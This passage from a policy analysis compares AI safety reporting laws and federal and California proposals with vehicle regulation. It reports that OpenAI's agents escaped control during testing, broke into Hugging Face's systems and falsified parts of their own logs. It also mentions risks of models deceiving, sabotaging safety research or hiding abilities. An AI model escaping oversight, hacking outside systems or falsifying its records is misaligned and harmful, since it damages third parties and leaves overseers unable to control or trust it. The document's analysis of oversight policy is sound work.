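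The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required special safeguards against such a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

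OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card released with the model.

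Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous. The Midas Project also questioned the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nolan adds that OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

The dispute is largely about whether a company can use the document announcing a model's release to settle what its framework means. OpenAI probably complied if it only explained what the framework had always meant, but if the explanation changed the meaning, the company should have published and justified it as a change to the framework. A court would probably care how OpenAI read the disputed passage before it had a model to release, and internal messages might show this. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor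 deny an investigation.

State attorneys general became more publicly involved after the Hugging Face break-in in July. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states, which made demands but imposed no penalty. California opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

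California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The first two allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but that law covers only statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's published framework.

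The older laws also offer California remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted only those occasions, the penalties would total just over $200,000, so a court order would matter much more to both sides.

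None of these allegations has been tried. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports California's claim that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, even an attorney general with a subpoena can spend months trying to obtain the records that would prove a report false.

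Several other actions against AI developers are unrelated to safety reports. Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and other users (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining OpenAI and other developers, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and no federal law requires the kind of report that SB 53 does. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

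As of early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no penalty under the law was publicly known. Reporting duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun. The European Commission had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and no fine was publicly known there either. The Commission can start with an informal dialogue and then send a formal request for information, in which it must state the purpose and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. It doesn't have to announce either step, so its first requests may not become public.

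This record could reflect good compliance, weak detection or slow investigation. Cruise reached its federal settlements about a year after its crash, even though officials had a video. Enforcement also depends on elected officials with other priorities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa and Kansas that month. Both states are suing OpenAI, and their new attorneys general could press those cases harder or drop them.

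### The incentive to promise less

When a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. Suppose one developer promises that ten outside experts will test each model, then uses eight. Another promises "appropriate testing" and uses two. The first developer has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, even though the first tested its model more thoroughly.

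Heavier fines give developers more reason to remove precise promises from their frameworks. If a company has a 2% chance of breaking a promise by accident, making that promise adds at most $20,000 to its expected costs when the maximum fine is $1 million. When the maximum is $600 million, the promise adds as much as $12 million, and a careful lawyer would advise deleting it. The EU avoids part of this problem because its largest fines are for breaching duties in the AI Act, which a developer can't weaken by rewriting its own framework.

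There is little evidence yet on how strongly penalties encourage companies to write vague frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording throughout the frameworks companies wrote before SB 53 took effect, so fines under that law cannot have caused it. Companies also have reasons to be specific, since business customers and prospective employees may distrust a framework that commits the company to nothing. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why a company might still prefer vague wording. Critics could challenge OpenAI because its framework linked a named risk level to particular safeguards, and the easiest way to avoid another challenge would be to make that link less specific.

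Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company may adopt a safety plan "of your choice" and change it as needed. Lawmakers could raise the floor by requiring minimum contents. Under SB 53, a company can cover a required subject in a sentence that commits it to nothing. A stricter law could require the following for every danger threshold:

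- the test the company will use, and the result that counts as crossing the threshold
- the safeguards that must be working before release once a model crosses it
- the named post whose holder decides whether the safeguards are ready
- the evidence the company will accept when it has no direct test for an ability

Requiring OpenAI to say in advance which proxy tests could rule out long-range autonomy would have narrowed the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, so they could set them too high. Detailed requirements also go out of date, and a company might do only what they require.

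Rules on what a report must contain achieve little if officials accept token answers. LawAI describes the training-data summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under California's AB 2013 as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. If the attorney general treats these summaries as adequate, other companies will have no reason to write more. The first transparency reports under SB 53 could set the standard for that law in the same way. Asking a company early on to correct a report that lacks detail might therefore do more good than fining it several years later.

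Legislators could also punish developers more heavily for concealing a departure from their commitments than for admitting one. A developer that promised ten testers but used eight could say so in its transparency report, explain why, and face a small penalty or none. If it claimed to have used ten, it would face a fine based on its turnover. Developers could then make precise commitments without risking a large fine for a minor lapse. A company might abuse this by admitting the same departure at every release, so the law would need to limit how often a developer could explain a departure instead of complying.

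## How far the vehicle model fits frontier AI

Lawmakers can copy a filing deadline, a safety case or a cybersecurity plan from vehicle law into AI law almost word for word, but vehicle rules depend on facts about cars that may not hold for AI. A car does one job, cars crash often enough for officials to count the crashes, and a manufacturer can recall a faulty car.

### What carries over

A software update can make a safety report out of date for both cars and AI models. Waymo's August 2025 release led its cars to drive past stopped school buses, and OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Neither H.R. 7390, the 2026 vehicle bill, nor California's SB 53 defines which updates need a new document. The EU's AI code requires a revised report once the old justification for release no longer holds, a rule that would also suit vehicle law.

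The maker also holds most of the evidence in both fields. The best record of Cruise's 2023 crash was the robotaxi's own video, and outside investigators needed OpenAI's activity logs to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs, which a car doesn't do to its sensor records. An AI reporting law should therefore require developers to explain how they store their records where the model cannot alter them, which no vehicle bill required.

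Neither field has a settled performance standard. In mid-2026 NHTSA was still preparing to ask for comments on driving competencies, ten years after it first requested safety assessments. AI is further behind. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its main requirements, including comparable transparency reports and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If a law required comparable reports immediately, the reports developers submitted would probably not be comparable.

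The AV START Act of 2017 included a sensible clause that would have ended the duty to report on a subject once a federal standard covered it. An AI law could include the same clause, but the vehicle record suggests adding a deadline, because officials can always say they need more evidence before setting a standard. The law could give an agency three years to propose at least one minimum test or publish its reasons for not doing so.

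State AI laws have left out a useful part of the vehicle model, which is reporting before testing. NHTSA's 2016 letter was due before a company tested a new system on public roads, and AV START would have required a report at testing as well as before sale. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only at deployment, so OpenAI didn't have to produce one before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A developer could file a short report before testing a model's hacking ability, stating which systems the model can reach and who can stop it.

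### Where the comparison strains

| Feature | Automated vehicle | Frontier model | Would a change to the report help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving, within set conditions | Almost anything a user asks | Partly, by limiting the claim to named users and tools |
| Harms | Crashes, with miles to divide them by | Small failures are countable, catastrophes are not | Partly, by counting near misses |
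| Benchmark | A human driver | None for most uses | Partly, by comparing people with and without the model |
| Correction | NHTSA can order a recall | No state agency can order one under the reporting laws | No; a legislature must create the power |
| Copies in circulation | Owners can bring cars in, or the maker can update them | Nobody can retrieve downloaded weights | Only before publication |

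A reporting law could give AI models something like a robotaxi's operating limits. The developer would state in its report which customers may use the model, which tools it may use and how long it may work unsupervised. The law would treat any release outside those limits as a release without a report. This would do little to restrict a public chatbot, since its stated limits would let anyone ask it almost anything.

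Developers can count the harms from minor AI failures fairly easily, because they have far more conversations to sample than carmakers have miles. Catastrophic risk is harder to estimate. Road injuries outnumber deaths by a known ratio, so an analyst who knows a fleet's injury rate can roughly estimate its death rate long before the fleet has driven far enough to measure it. There is no such ratio for AI. Suppose developers reported 1,000 cases of a model getting past its barriers without hurting anyone. The reports would be useful because they would show officials which barriers fail, but officials could not calculate how many more cases to expect before one killed 50 people. Developers therefore have to base their case about catastrophic risk on what the model can do, and an outsider has to judge that case.

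A well-designed experiment could partly supply the missing benchmark. To measure how much a model helps an attacker, a developer can give one group of novices access to the internet and another group access to both the internet and the model. Suppose 4 of 50 people complete a laboratory task without the model and 12 of 50 complete it with the model. The report could then state that the success rate tripled. The state laws already exclude information available elsewhere in much the same form, which implies such a comparison, but they don't require anyone to run it.

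But human driving also provides a benchmark for tolerable harm, since the public already tolerates about 40,000 American road deaths a year. Nobody has agreed on a tolerable number of biological attacks, so a trial showing that a model triples the success rate isn't enough to decide whether to release it. A legislature or regulator would have to set that limit or leave it to the developer, as current laws do.

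Correcting a model on the developer's own servers is technically easier than correcting a car. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus repair across its fleet, while a developer can switch off a hosted model almost at once. The American states lack an official with the power to order a developer to do so. The European Commission has had the power to recall general-purpose models since August 2026. Better reports would help an official decide when to use such a power, but they can't replace it.

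Published weights are the hardest case because no change to the reporting duty would help after publication. A law could borrow AV START's waiting period and apply it only to releases of weights, for example by requiring the report 60 days beforehand. It could also require the developer to test the model after training away its refusals, as someone who downloads it might do. The delay would slow open-weight developers but not their competitors with hosted models, and a developer beyond the law's reach could ignore it.

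### Whether reports are enough

Supporters of starting with reports argue that governments need better evidence before they can write lasting rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues therefore call SB 53 a "critical first step" and add that California's experience could inform federal policy. John Bailey's October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also treats reporting as the right first step.

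The history of vehicle regulation gives this view mixed support. Regulators learned little from the voluntary self-assessments, which led to no standard. Compulsory crash reports, which covered specific events and went to an agency that could act on them, have been more useful. In 2024, partly because of such reports, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after its cars had hit gates, chains and other obstacles. Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles the next year.

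Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants outside verification, government standards and emergency powers, is right that this second condition matters. Weak safety reports have done limited damage in vehicle policy because NHTSA can demand a recall regardless of what the manufacturer wrote. A state that copies the reporting requirement without the recall power adopts the weaker of the two safeguards.

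The usual objection, that a standard written too early would lock in poor tests, is a fair argument against detailed standards but a weaker one against a power to stop a release. NHTSA can order a recall for a defect that creates an unreasonable risk even when no performance standard covers it, and no federal standard specified how Waymo's cars should behave around school buses. A legislature could likewise let officials act on a demonstrated danger years before anyone agrees on a full set of tests. This would lead to more disputes in court, since "unreasonable risk" is much vaguer than a stopping distance.

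Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer read the vehicle debate differently in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. They argue that Congress could have saved many of the more than 278,000 people who died in American traffic from 2018 to 2024 by passing the 2017 vehicle bills. They blame safety advocates who warned that the public would become crash-test dummies, and they want governments to regulate on the basis of real-world results instead of speculative fears.

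They are right that delay does harm and that people who die for lack of a safer product are easy to overlook, but their example is weaker than it looks. Federal law already let companies sell self-driving cars with ordinary controls, and Waymo expanded under California's permit system without either bill. Even in late 2025, its fleet drove only about 100 million miles a year, and human drivers would cause one or two deaths over that distance. Congress would have had to speed up the industry enormously to prevent a noticeable share of the 278,000 deaths.

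The failed bills would also have required safety reports, so their failure can't show that reporting requirements lead to deaths. Frazier and Thierer's argument applies more strongly to approval requirements or long waiting periods, which would hold back useful products along with dangerous ones. Some of the harm from AI is also no longer speculative, since models broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, although nobody has yet shown that a model contributed to a mass-casualty attack.

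### Trading reports for state law

Frazier and Thierer would bar states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. This is called preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Sponsors of federal bills on vehicles and on AI have offered companies preemption alongside new federal duties.

Under ordinary vehicle law, a federal safety standard displaces a different state standard only for the same aspect of performance, and a state can generally write its own standard where no federal one exists. The 2017 bills would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles before any federal standard for automated driving existed. In return, the public would have received safety reports. H.R. 7390 offers a similar exchange, but with a safety case that the manufacturer keeps.

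The first serious attempt at preemption in AI, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, offered no safety duties in exchange. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some of the broadband funding of states whose laws it targeted.

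The administration has also lobbied against individual bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286, a Republican bill resembling SB 53, was "unfixable", and that the bill failed in the state Senate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state law without Congress. It may well be right, but a state can give in to pressure before any court rules on the question.

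On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws governing how companies build models. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer and civil rights law. The sponsors presented the draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a way to protect Americans and support innovation under one set of rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

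Critics objected more to the draft's preemption of state law than to the federal framework itself. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year ban, fearing that companies would use it in court against many other state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

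Companies have a legitimate interest in uniform rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumes preemption would cause. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025. It is poor evidence about frontier reporting, where the three state laws are already nearly alike.

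Preemption would also stop the state experiments that the case for reporting first depends on. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits but California, under its current law, will not, so comparing the two might show whether audits improve reports. Congress could preserve much of this experimentation by following the older vehicle rule and overriding a state duty only after a federal duty on the same subject has taken effect.

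Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Deciding which law is more protective can be difficult. Suppose federal law required reports within five days of any serious break-in by a model, while a state required them within two days but only when someone was hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its rule would cover fewer incidents. Congress could avoid the problem by letting both duties stand whenever a company can obey both, but companies would then not get the single rulebook they wanted from the exchange.

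### Federal proposals after the midterms

The proposals under consideration differ in how far they combine filing duties with outside review, approval before release, and correction (an official's power to order changes or stop a model).

| Proposal | Filing | Review | Approval | Correction | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Model information, risk plans and incident reports | Independent verification organisations | No | Emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incidents; planned revision spares stricter laws |
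| Senate draft | Not settled | Testing, with the choice of tester in dispute | No general approval, but a power to block releases | The same blocking power | Overrides it |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frameworks and incident reports | Outside checks | None announced | Emergency power to stop a model | Lets states go further |
| California's recommendations | More incident reporting, and computing used to automate AI research | Licensed organisations, from training onwards | None announced | Emergency shutdown order | Would become state law |

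Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into separate bills and introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

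Unlike a vehicle recall, that power also covers models the company has not released. But officials could not use it for ordinary defects, such as a developer having tested the wrong version of a model, because those are not imminent catastrophes. The order might not have helped with Hugging Face either, because OpenAI worked out its agents' probable role only after the attack had ended.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The election on 3 November changed the bargaining by giving Democrats at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the revision would also expand incident reporting and require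 audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The current bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

The Senate draft would give the government the most direct control over release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

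This is weaker than approval, because a model could go on sale if officials did nothing. Officials would need the test results some weeks before release to use the power in time, so the bill would also need an advance filing deadline, which SB 53 lacks. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September. The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the election, Cruz said he hoped for a bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), but by then he will no longer chair the Commerce Committee.

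Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wants companies to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, and an outsider to check that they have, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so it is not yet clear whether the check would have to come before release.

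Other members of Congress want advanced systems to need government approval before release. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would keep these systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. One of Trump's executive orders, by contrast, rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In June he invited developers to submit models for a voluntary 30-day review.

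The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and demand documents, but they can't easily legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. They would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans to override a veto if every member voted. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, lawmakers had no clear consensus in early December on the main provisions or on preemption. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House in January and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

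### California's recommendations

The report Newsom's administration released on 18 November combines more of these powers than any of the three federal proposals. Licensed organisations would test models against the state's standards, with enough access to do so, and send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. Officials would then see evidence developers can withhold under SB 53.

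It is less clear what would happen to a model that failed. If the law barred its release, the testing organisation would in effect have the power to approve models, much as a technical service greatly influences the approval of a European car. If the failure were only reported, officials would have to decide whether the danger justified an emergency order.

The state could issue the shutdown order on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. California's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had gone wrong. The loss-of-control ground would fit an event like the Hugging Face attack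 better than the FRONTIER Act's standard does, because the escape of hundreds of agents from a test is evidence of lost control even when no catastrophe is near. But the order could not disable copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

The recommendations also propose limits on recursive self-improvement, which have no counterpart in vehicle law. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap the practice. The governor's office describes this as a power to set limits, while Bullock, who praised the report, called it a ban, according to Newsroom America. Companies already use AI for much of their research, so a ban would require a precise line between helping engineers and replacing them. With a power to set limits, officials could instead start from the disclosed figures and adjust the cap.

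None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. In a regular session, California's constitution generally bars them from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the chamber votes to waive the delay. Without a waiver, a bill would have to wait until after 4 January, when Xavier Becerra becomes governor. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, has urged Newsom to call a special session, where the waiting period doesn't apply. Otherwise the decision will fall to Becerra, who has called the recommendations a starting point.
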